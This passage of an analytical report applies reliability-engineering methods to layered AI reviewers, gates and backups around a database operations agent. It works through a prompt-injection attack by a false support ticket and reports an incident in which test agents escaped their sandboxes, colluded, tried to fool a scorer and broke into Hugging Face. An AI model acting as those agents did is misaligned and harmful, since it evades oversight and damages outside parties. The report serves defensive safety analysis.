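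These component probabilities are invented, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate real ones. Their formula also assumes that the shared components fail independently, so it overstates the risk if, say, an overloaded host also causes the connector to return incomplete data.

### A beta factor from nine judges

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate β from the nine-judge study. They round its result to two effective votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. They then assume a miss rate of 0.1 and solve the common-shock equations, which gives a shock probability of about 0.046 and a beta factor of about 0.46. By their account, the expected range under the safety standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. On this reading, choosing models from different vendors leaves about ten times as much shared failure as engineers accept in diverse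 industrial controllers.

The comparison indicates the scale, but the second digit of 0.46 means little, because using the study's own correlation of 0.39 instead of the rounded value would give 0.42. The judges also compared sentences rather than database commands.

A beta factor of 0.46 is the largest these figures allow. The model attributes as much of the overlap as possible to shocks that make every reviewer miss, although some of it may come from commands that are merely difficult. This matters a great deal for larger groups but not for two reviewers, because the correlation and the miss rate already fix the rate at which both miss at about 0.049.

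### The running example with a shared cause

With a beta factor of 0.46 and a miss rate of 0.1, the calculation for the company's two reviewers is:

1. The probability of a common shock is 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.046.
2. Without a shock, each reviewer misses with probability (0.1 − 0.046)/(1 − 0.046) = 0.0566.
3. Both miss with probability 0.046 + 0.954 × 0.0566² = 0.049.

The agent issues 1,000 destructive commands a year, so 49 of them now get past both reviewers instead of 10. If recovery fails 1 time in 100, the company should expect

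1,000 × 0.049 × 0.01 = 0.49 unrecoverable losses a year,

about five times the original 0.1.

Now suppose that the agent's administrator credential can also delete the backups, and that recovery fails half the time as a result. The expected number becomes

1,000 × 0.049 × 0.5 = 24.5 a year,

or about one every two weeks. The table repeats both calculations for other beta factors. The values above zero are the ones that Ghanem and Al-Bander assign to different arrangements. They derived 0.46 from the judges, took 0.05 from the top of the range for industrial electronics, and chose the other two.

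| Beta factor | Arrangement | Both reviewers miss | Losses a year if recovery fails 1 time in 100 | Losses a year if recovery fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent failures | 1.0% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | Different vendors' models, plus a check by fixed rules | 1.4% | 0.14 | 7 |
| 0.46 | Different vendors' models and tools | 4.9% | 0.49 | 24.5 |
| 0.70 | Different versions of a model, with shared tools, filters or host | 7.1% | 0.71 | 35 |
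| 0.90 | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and host | 9.0% | 0.90 | 45 |

In this example, the shared credential matters more than the shared model. It multiplies the losses by 50, whereas even complete overlap between the reviewers could multiply them by only 10. The figure of one half is an assumption, but the conclusion holds as long as the credential raises the failure rate of recovery from 1% to more than 10%. The shared credential is also much easier to correct, because the company can revoke a permission in an afternoon and test the result, while the overlap between two language models may be impossible to remove.

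The miss rate of 1 in 10 may be far too low if it was measured with planted commands and the agent runs on a model related to the reviewers'. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a fault reaches an auditor only after the agent has missed it. If the agent and both reviewers each miss 1 in 10 of all such faults, and a beta factor of 0.46 applies to all three, about 46% of the faults the agent misses will also get past both reviewers. With protected backups, this would lead to 4.6 unrecoverable losses a year.

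### Adding more reviewers

In the common-shock model, *k* reviewers that share the same components all miss a command with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

As *k* grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving γ. With a shock probability of 0.046, adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below 4.6%. Two reviewers with independent failures would reach 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that one reviewer with unrelated technology can be worth more than any number of similar ones. They concede that the 1% is an ideal. Under their assumptions, using models from different vendors lowers the miss rate only to 4.9%, and even the arrangement with fixed-rule checks has a miss rate of 1.4% on faults those checks do not cover.

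The height of the floor is much less certain than its existence. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same figures for pairs are compatible with a model that has no common shocks. In that alternative, the overlap comes only from differences in difficulty between faults, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Ghanem and Al-Bander now report both models:

| Reviewers | All miss, with common shocks | All miss, with varying difficulty |
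|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The models agree exactly for one and two reviewers but differ by a factor of almost five for nine reviewers. A company that has tested only pairs therefore cannot tell whether a third reviewer would catch almost none of the remaining misses or one-third of them.

Results from the nine judges suggest that the common-shock model is too pessimistic for a group of that size. Given their average error rate of roughly 32% and a correlation of 0.39, the model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 15% of the sentence pairs. They were all wrong on only 5.1%.

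For this reason, reliability engineers use models with more parameters. The binomial failure rate model has one for individual failures, one for how often shocks occur, and one for the chance that a shock disables any given component. For AI reviewers, a shock might be a misleading comment in a script that fools each reviewer half the time. Adding reviewers would help in that case, but not if they all lacked a fact they needed.

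Lagos and Ávila show how much the choice of model can matter. They adjusted six models of simultaneous failure so that all had the same beta factor for any pair of components, then applied them to systems with 30 components. With a beta factor of 0.5, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.94 to 15. The lowest figure came from a model in which shocks destroy every component but individual failures are far more common, and the highest from one in which every shock disables about half the components. Studying only pairs of components would not have distinguished these models. A better model requires data on how often exactly two, three or more components fail together.

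### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, individual and pairwise error rates do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose, for example, that each of three reviewers misses 10% of destructive commands and each pair misses 5% together. All three might miss the same 5%. Or every missed command might get past exactly two reviewers, so that the third always blocks it and no destructive command runs.

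He then measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and small open-weight models. Every model was wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no system that picks one of the models' answers could have got those problems right. For reviewers with a veto, the corresponding figure is the share of destructive commands that still run.

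For comparison, Chen estimated how often all 67 language models would fail on the same problem from data on pairs alone. His statistical model gives each language model a hidden score on every problem, and a score below a threshold means a wrong answer. The hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair was wrong together. This predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. Another statistical model, which makes extreme failures more likely to coincide, predicted 2.6%.

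The gap grew with the size of the group. A simpler version of the model, which uses only the average correlation, matched the observed rate for pairs, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. Common shocks would produce this pattern. Fitting the correlations to pairs can hide a small set of problems that every member of the group fails, and those problems come to account for most of the joint failures as the group grows.

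The evidence rests on only 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of total failure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also had to adjust the fitted correlations to make them mathematically consistent, which lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74 and may have exaggerated the gap. The programming results support the same conclusion, but they come from 18 models and include only 5 total failures among 63 problems.

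An earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between the models' error indicators, 0.53, as the correlation between their hidden scores. The average correlation between hidden scores was 0.78. This mistake, which other analysts could easily repeat, made the observed rate look 32 times as high as the prediction. The ρ in this section's formulas is the correlation between error indicators, so an analyst who simulates reviewers with hidden scores has to convert it to the correlation between those scores first.

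The form of the question also mattered. At least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly when they were multiple choice, but when Chen removed the answer options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Five language models graded the free responses, so some of the 10 could be shared grading errors. Still, some difference is to be expected, because in a large group at least one model will often guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. A reviewer that can only approve or block can also catch a destructive command by luck. If a large panel has a very low joint miss rate, the company should check how many harmless commands the panel blocks before concluding that its members complement one another.

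### The rule that combines the verdicts

All these calculations assume that software combines the reviewers' verdicts correctly. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, drop that assumption for a system in which three models vote. If the voting rule itself fails with probability *v*, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ.

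Adding more models cannot reduce the result below *v*. In the running example, the combining software might run a command whenever a reviewer fails to answer in time. If such errors let 1% of destructive commands through, the joint miss rate rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. With independent reviewers, it would double from 1% to 2%. The better the reviewers, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from the combining software.

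Tunctürk and colleagues tested their approach on a program that extracts official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. Three models each processed nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of its 87 valid runs, and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once, because of how its rule handled a missing answer. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them omitted a hazard statement.

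The researchers used the models' separate results to estimate that the voting system would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time if its voting rule failed 1 time in 1,000. Their estimates for single models were 0.05% to 3.6% for the best and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions and leave out sampling error. If the voting rule failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which removes most of its advantage over the middle model. They recommend comparing a redundant system with its best member and testing the combining rule like any other component.

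Shared causes had little effect in their calculation. With a perfect voting rule, increasing the shared fraction from 0 to 1 raised the upper estimate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. They define this fraction as a share of the best model's failures, and that model hardly ever failed, so even a fraction of 1 added few shared failures. They also assumed the fraction instead of measuring it. The 267 valid runs covered only nine substances, so many were near repetitions, and the experiment works better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about these models.

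### Grading independence on three axes

A beta factor describes shared technology, but an auditor can also depend on the people who pay for it or on the records it reads. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes and use the lowest of the three as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the agent | Who could falsify the records undetected |
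|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and host | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, filters or host | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | A different vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | The provider, but only before it commits the record |
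| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate path to the data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that vouches for the record |

If a vendor will not disclose which components it uses, the technology grade cannot exceed 1.

To see what the grades imply, they calculated how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. They multiplied three values: the probability that the auditor catches the fault, the probability that it reports a fault it has caught, and a value that is 1 if the records preserve any trace of the fault and 0 if they don't. In their example, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family as the first and reads the provider's logs. The auditor catches 9.9% of the faults that leave a trace and the team reports 60% of those, so the audit finds and reports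 5.9% of them. It finds none of the faults that require tamper-evident records to detect.

An outside firm that used the agent's own model family but had tamper-evident records would find at least 8.9% of each type of fault. An internal team with different technology and equally good records would find at least 51.6%. These rates follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared, not from measurements of real audits. Changing two of the parameters within plausible limits shifts the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%.

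They use the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved favourable verdict needs to defeat only one axis. An average would hide this weakness, and in their model it overstated the worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades. The lowest grade is also crude, since it overstated the protection in 27% of the combinations, and grade 1 covers audits that find anywhere from none to 51.6% of the faults in the worst case. They therefore require auditors to publish all three grades and identify the lowest.

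A high evidence grade also does not show that a record is complete. One verification company that applied the grades to its own work had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped reading exactly at the software's size limit. A signature on such a record would still be valid, just as a signed log could accurately preserve only the first 1,000 rows of a deletion that affected 11,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include a description of what it covers and leaves out.

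Suppose a second team in the company runs both reviewers, the reviewers use the same model, tools and host as the operations agent, and the agent's administrator credential can rewrite the logs. The reviewers' grades are 1 for control, 0 for technology and 0 for evidence. Buying another vendor's model for the reviewers could raise the technology grade, but the overall grade would stay at 0 until the company moved the logs out of the agent's reach.

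## Deliberate action by attackers and by the agents themselves

The reviewers' miss rate of 1 in 10 is an average over the destructive commands that the operations agent issues by mistake. But an attacker who wants to destroy the company's data will look for a single command or document that defeats several barriers, even if it would rarely turn up in ordinary work.

For accidents, the joint miss rate is the average of *d*ᴬ(*x*) × *d*ᴮ(*x*), the product of the two reviewers' chances of missing command *x*, over the commands that the agent happens to issue. An attacker with time to search gets the largest value among the commands that he can bring about:

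P(both miss) = max [*d*ᴬ(*x*) × *d*ᴮ(*x*)].

The miss rate for the worst command can be far above the average. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 destructive commands has a 95% chance of getting past each of the two reviewers. Such commands add less than 0.001 to the joint miss rate for accidents, which is too little to notice in a test. An attacker who finds one gets past both reviewers 90% of the time, and can try again after a failure.

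### One document that the agent and its reviewers all read

Suppose an outsider claims in a support ticket to the company that a table of live bookings is a leftover copy and that the company has approved its removal. The operations agent reads the ticket during maintenance and issues a command to delete the table. Both reviewers read the same ticket to judge whether the command fits the task, and conclude that it does.

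In the fault tree, the destructive command and the two misses were three basic events. The malicious ticket causes all three, so the cut set shrinks to two events, the ticket and a failed recovery. If the agent's credential can also delete the backups, the ticket can include an instruction to delete them, and a single document may be enough to destroy the data permanently.

The attack therefore needs its own branch in the tree, with probabilities that apply once the ticket has arrived. As an invented example, suppose 20 such documents reach the agent each year. The agent obeys 30% of them, both reviewers approve half of the resulting commands, and recovery fails 1 time in 100. The company should then expect

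20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 unrecoverable losses a year from this kind of attack.

An analyst who kept the old miss rates and multiplied them would use 0.01 instead of 0.5 and get 0.0006, which is fifty times too low. If the ticket also contains a request for the backups, and recovery then fails 80% of the time, the correct figure rises to 2.4 a year.

The number of attacks is the least certain input. An attacker who succeeds will probably repeat the method, and others may copy it, whereas a damaging accident doesn't make further accidents more common. It is therefore safer to report separately the chance of loss once an attack reaches the agent. With protected backups, each malicious document that reaches the agent has a 0.15% chance of causing an unrecoverable loss, and the company can multiply that by the number of attacks it wants to plan for.

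### Whether correlations matter against an intelligent adversary

A more radical objection applies to any attempt to borrow safety methods from fields such as nuclear engineering. Correlations between barriers describe how often they fail together when inputs arise by chance, but an intelligent adversary can cause joint failures that would hardly ever happen by accident. On this view, measured correlations are irrelevant for powerful AI systems, and the only fields worth learning from are those that also face intelligent opponents.

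The objection is right about low correlations. In an earlier example, one reviewer missed only database migrations and the other missed only shell scripts, so nothing got past both. An attacker could get past both by writing a migration that runs a shell script. Until someone did, the company's records would show no failures shared by the two reviewers.

If two reviewers share a weakness, an attacker has to find only that one to get past both. High correlations between reviewers' failures can show the company where shared weaknesses are likely, so they are a warning about both accidents and attacks, while low correlations are reassuring mainly about accidents. The company can also look for shared weaknesses without statistics, by counting how many barriers someone could defeat by changing each document, credential or setting.

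An attacker cannot defeat every barrier with a clever input. An offline backup, for example, doesn't process support tickets, so an attacker needs a credential or physical access to destroy it. Getting either is a separate step with its own chance of failure.

The objection does mean that an analyst can't take a beta factor derived from accidental errors, such as the 0.46 from the nine judges, and use it in the attack branch. Until the company has tested its reviewers with misleading documents, the cautious choice for that branch is the upper limit on the joint miss rate, at which the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. Even that limit must be calculated from miss rates under attack, which may be much higher than 1 in 10.

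### Seven alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

Developers also rely on several layers of protection when they train a model, in the hope that it won't want to cause harm in the first place. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether those layers would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer;
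- AI feedback, in which a model that follows written principles does some or all of the rating;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals;
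- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes that might affect many techniques, then used the literature to argue which techniques are prone to which. One failure mode is collusion between AI systems. It can affect AI feedback, because the model that gives the ratings might collude with the model in training, but not human feedback, because only people give the ratings.

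| Technique | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Deception early in training | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging is no easier than doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
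| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Dangerous generalization means a model behaves well in situations covered by its alignment training but badly outside them.

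The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, also have the most overlap in their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows in the table, and both are prone to all five failure modes that affect human feedback. By this table, adding both to human feedback would cover none of its five weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques alone is risky. They suggest more research on combining debate with representation engineering, since the only failure mode the two share in the table is dangerous generalization.

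The table's definitions don't support that suggestion. A "No" means that a condition doesn't undermine the technique, not that the technique would keep people safe under that condition. Representation engineering works on one model at a time, so collusion doesn't interfere with it, but this is no reason to think it would stop two models from colluding.

The judgements are also conceptual. The table has no probabilities, so an unlikely danger counts as much as a likely one. Two techniques prone to the same condition might still fail on different occasions. Some entries are inconsistent with the text. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four. They call the analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it. They also leave out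 monitoring and safety evaluations, so the table doesn't cover the barriers around a deployed agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two of those failure modes, deception and collusion, require AI systems to act against their own safeguards. In July 2026, a large group of agents did something close to this during tests at OpenAI and ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

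OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what followed. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

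OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and supposedly isolated from the rest. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some turned to an internal service that all the agents used to install software packages. They noticed traces of other agents there and began to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

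Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

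Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were pursuing a passing score and treated other people's security as an obstacle, which was enough to lead to the attack even without hostility towards Hugging Face.

### The incident on a bow-tie

A useful top event for the centre of the diagram is "an agent reaches the public internet without permission". This happened on 8 July, and the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to prevent the worst consequence. The causes on the left include the impossible tasks and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The consequences on the right include the break-in and the use of outside accounts whose credentials the agents had found online.

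| Barrier | Side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity | Left | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Separate sandboxes | Left | Agents communicated through the package service |
| Limits on outgoing network traffic | Left | They blocked a direct attempt, but agents got out through the package service |
| Repairs after an earlier compromise | Left | OpenAI closed the known routes, and agents found others |
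| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Right | The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Right | The company cut off access on 13 July |

The sandboxes and the network limits both depended on the package service, though most diagrams would show them as separate barriers. The service carried the agents' messages and gave the agents a way out. Before July, many agents shared a credential for it, and in late June some of them exploited a flaw that let them use this credential to gain administrator rights.

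OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. Agents had left each other messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, so in control-structure terms the alert worked but nobody gave the stop command. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI wiped it, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed testing on 7 July, but a new message board appeared the next day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

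Luck may have helped limit the damage. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. Because the stop is unexplained, it doesn't belong on the diagram as a barrier, just as the low river at the Norwegian dam didn't.

### Copies of one model are not independent

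About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

The timing is better evidence of dependence than that percentage, because about 480 of the 533 agents would also have joined if each had independently been 90% likely to do so. Participation was around 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and it passed 90% later that day. One discovery changed hundreds of decisions, so an analyst who had estimated each agent's chance of misbehaving in isolation and then multiplied those probabilities would have been badly wrong.

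The messages made this partly a cascading failure, which better isolation might have prevented. But the agents' shared training was also a common cause. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently independently. METR also noticed that agents immediately understood very terse messages, and suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Pan and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents built on one model often failed together, so they reject multiplying such agents' reliabilities.

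There is little evidence about mixing models. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts for METR by searching for users of the board. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of them (about 10%) but made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. It may have been less prone to join, or its runs may have ended sooner. Many copies of it still took part, and it came from the same developer as the other agents.

The copies did not all behave alike. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another agent on the board vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, and the proposing agent complied. A copy of the same model can therefore sometimes catch what another would have done, which is a reason to give same-model reviewers some credit. The value of an objection depended on whether it could stop the action. The veto prevented the email,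 but the refusal removed only one of hundreds of participants from the attack. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

METR's investigation was not independent of the models it examined, because METR used one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read in full. One analysis agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check, said that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no sign that either agent was lying, but could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

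Later agents can also use what earlier agents discovered. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. The company in the running example should therefore ask whether its agent can leave notes for later tasks. Suppose the agent finds a way around the reviewers in one task out of a million. If it can't pass the method on, the company should expect one such task a year. If it leaves a note that every later task can read, and nobody removes it, an average of about 370,000 of the year's million tasks will run after the discovery.

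### What the incident cannot show about frequency

The 700 agents that joined the attack shared one message board and reacted to the same discovery, so they are closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often agents attack outside companies. The denominator is also unclear, because METR studied agents that had used the board, but tens of thousands of others ran in the same tests. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Pan and colleagues advise using incident reports that lack a denominator to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

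The conditions were also unusual. The agents were told to break into software, many had impossible tasks, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that it uses in its products. An operations agent that tidies a bookings database has fewer reasons to attack anyone, but it may well be given an impossible task, and its administrator credential would make an attack much easier.

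*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the incident with two others in which agents acted against real systems without permission. One involved Anthropic's tests, and the other involved both companies' models at the UK AI Security Institute. In all three, the testers had disabled some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Models from two developers misbehaved under these conditions, so a company should check for them even if it buys its agent and its reviewers from different vendors. The paper does not compare these tests with others that had the same conditions but no incident, so it can't show how often such conditions lead to harm.

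Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is hard to apply to other settings because the total may include many runs that could not reach the internet. The rate among runs that could reach it could be far higher.

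## Reducing dependence between agent and barriers

At OpenAI, the sandboxes and the network limits both depended on one package service, and the agents used it to get past both. The company in the running example can look for such shared dependencies in its own system and remove them one at a time, though some dependence will remain after each change.

| Design change | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
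|---|---|---|
| Separate credential for the backups | One credential can no longer destroy both the data and the backups | Someone who can grant roles may restore the access, and the backups also copy data that the agent has already damaged |
| Authorization gate outside the model | A model's misreading cannot change the verdict | The rules may contain the same mistaken idea of what is safe |
| Offline recovery copy | A stolen password cannot reach the copy | Restoration may still need the same staff and login service as everything else |
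| Reviewer from another developer | The agent and the reviewer no longer share a base model | Both may have similar training data, and both still read the same input and follow the same policy |
| Separate input path for the reviewer | False or incomplete data from the agent's tools no longer reaches the reviewer | Both paths may lead back to one faulty record |
| Human review of the actual command | The approver no longer relies on the agent's summary | The approver may be tired, and relies on the software that displays the command |
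| Separate owners for the policies | One decision can no longer loosen every barrier | All the owners may face the same deadlines and false alarms |

The credential should come first because, by the earlier calculation, protecting the backups cuts expected losses from 24.5 a year to 0.49, even if the reviewers stay as they are.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A separate credential protects the backups only if the agent cannot obtain it or grant itself the same access. The company can prevent both by keeping the backups in another cloud account with different administrators. An offline copy also survives if those administrators' passwords are stolen, because no command sent over the network can reach a disconnected disk. But staff are unlikely to connect a disk every hour, and restoring from a weekly copy could lose up to a week of bookings, so the company would do well to keep both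 kinds of backup.

Restoring the data does not remove whatever led the agent to delete it. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs. Claude judged that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have met the same fault again. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements, but the company should still keep the agent stopped after a restoration until someone has found the cause.

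### A gate outside the model

An authorization gate is ordinary software that checks each tool call against fixed rules. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes one that governs more than 20 agents at a large cloud provider. It checks who the agent is acting for, which tool and function it is calling, with what values, and whether the circumstances allow the call, for example whether an incident is open. Any of these checks can block the call. The agents cannot write to network devices or the core platform. If a change is needed there, they pass it to a workflow that people wrote and tested in advance. They also cannot start the process in which several people approve a high-risk operation.

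Over eight months, the gate blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It delayed calls by an average of 3.2 milliseconds and blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations.

A gate like this only compares the name of a function or database with a list. It interprets nothing, so it avoids the errors that language models share, and a misleading comment in a script has no effect on the result. But someone has to write the list and may get it wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space and finds a directory called "/backups/active/". The agent takes "active" to mean backups that are still being compiled, and deletes the company's only usable restore points. It has permission to run the command, and the command matches the approved patterns.

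Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules match patterns in text and cannot express every constraint on meaning. They report no unauthorized writes in the eight months, which is good evidence that the gate enforced its rules, but a harmful write that the rules allowed would not have counted as unauthorized. A faulty rule also makes the same mistake every time, whereas a language model that misses a command in one run may catch it in the next.

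The company should therefore judge a gate by how many destructive commands it blocks that the reviewers would miss. Suppose the gate's rules would block 600 of the 1,000 destructive commands a year, mostly obvious ones such as deleting a whole table. If only 5 of those 600 are among the 49 that get past both reviewers, the gate reduces expected losses from 0.49 to 0.44 a year. It helps more against an attacker, who may be able to persuade both reviewers to approve deleting a table, because the rules would still block the command.

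### Who can change the gate

Suppose the agent's administrator credential lets it edit the gate's rules. If the gate blocks a command, the agent can change the rule and try again. The gate would pass every test that the company ran with fixed rules, but in practice it would stop only an agent that left the rules unchanged. Its success would depend on the same agent that issued the destructive command, so it would earn no credit under layer of protection analysis.

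In the system Malik and colleagues describe, the team responsible for each tool writes that tool's rules in a code repository, and designated reviewers have to approve every change. Approved changes take effect in under 30 seconds. An agent with permission to approve changes could rewrite its own limits almost at once, so the analyst has to treat the repository's permissions as part of the gate.

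Dividing the rules among teams also prevents a single owner from loosening all of them. After the provider gave up central ownership, the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. But faster changes can let teams grant exceptions faster, and separate owners under the same pressure may still loosen their rules in similar ways. The provider therefore sets some limits that no team can override. Malik and colleagues concede that the arrangement depends on every team having enough security expertise.

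The gate must also run exactly what the reviewers approved. In He and Yu's design, each reviewer signs a vote that contains a digital fingerprint of the proposal and its evidence, and the gate checks the signatures before it runs anything, so the agent cannot reword the command after the review. The database can still change, though. A table that was empty when the reviewers looked may hold live bookings a minute later. Wang and colleagues recommend tying each check to the version of the data it examined, so that the approval lapses if the data change.

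### Separate information for the reviewer

The errors of a reviewer from another developer will probably be somewhat less correlated with the agent's, but this helps little if both models believe the same false support ticket. According to Wang and colleagues, Luca Zanolini studied AI monitors that approve payments and found that every reliable way to fool them exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best equally safe rule that counted votes. Knowing which reviewers rely on the same source can therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses.

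In the running example, the reviewer could query the production database through its own read-only connection. If the agent's connector returned only the first 1,000 rows, the reviewer would still see that the command affects 11,000. To discover that the ticket was false, the reviewer would also have to check the approval system, because the database does not record whether a manager approved the deletion. He and Yu's validators get a view of the system's state that does not come from the agent, but they all read the same proposal and evidence. A hostile instruction hidden in either could reach every validator, which is one of the attacks the paper considers.

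Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, directly tested the value of a second path. They ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. In most runs, they dropped, delayed, shortened or altered one message between agents, or replaced it with an old one. They compared three arrangements. In a chain, a worker's evidence passed through a verifier to a final decision-maker. A "flat" arrangement added a direct path from the worker to the decision-maker. In a hierarchy, a supervisor delegated the work and judged the result.

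When messages were damaged, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, the chain 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%. Among cases the researchers could match across all arrangements and models, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching the language model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5%.

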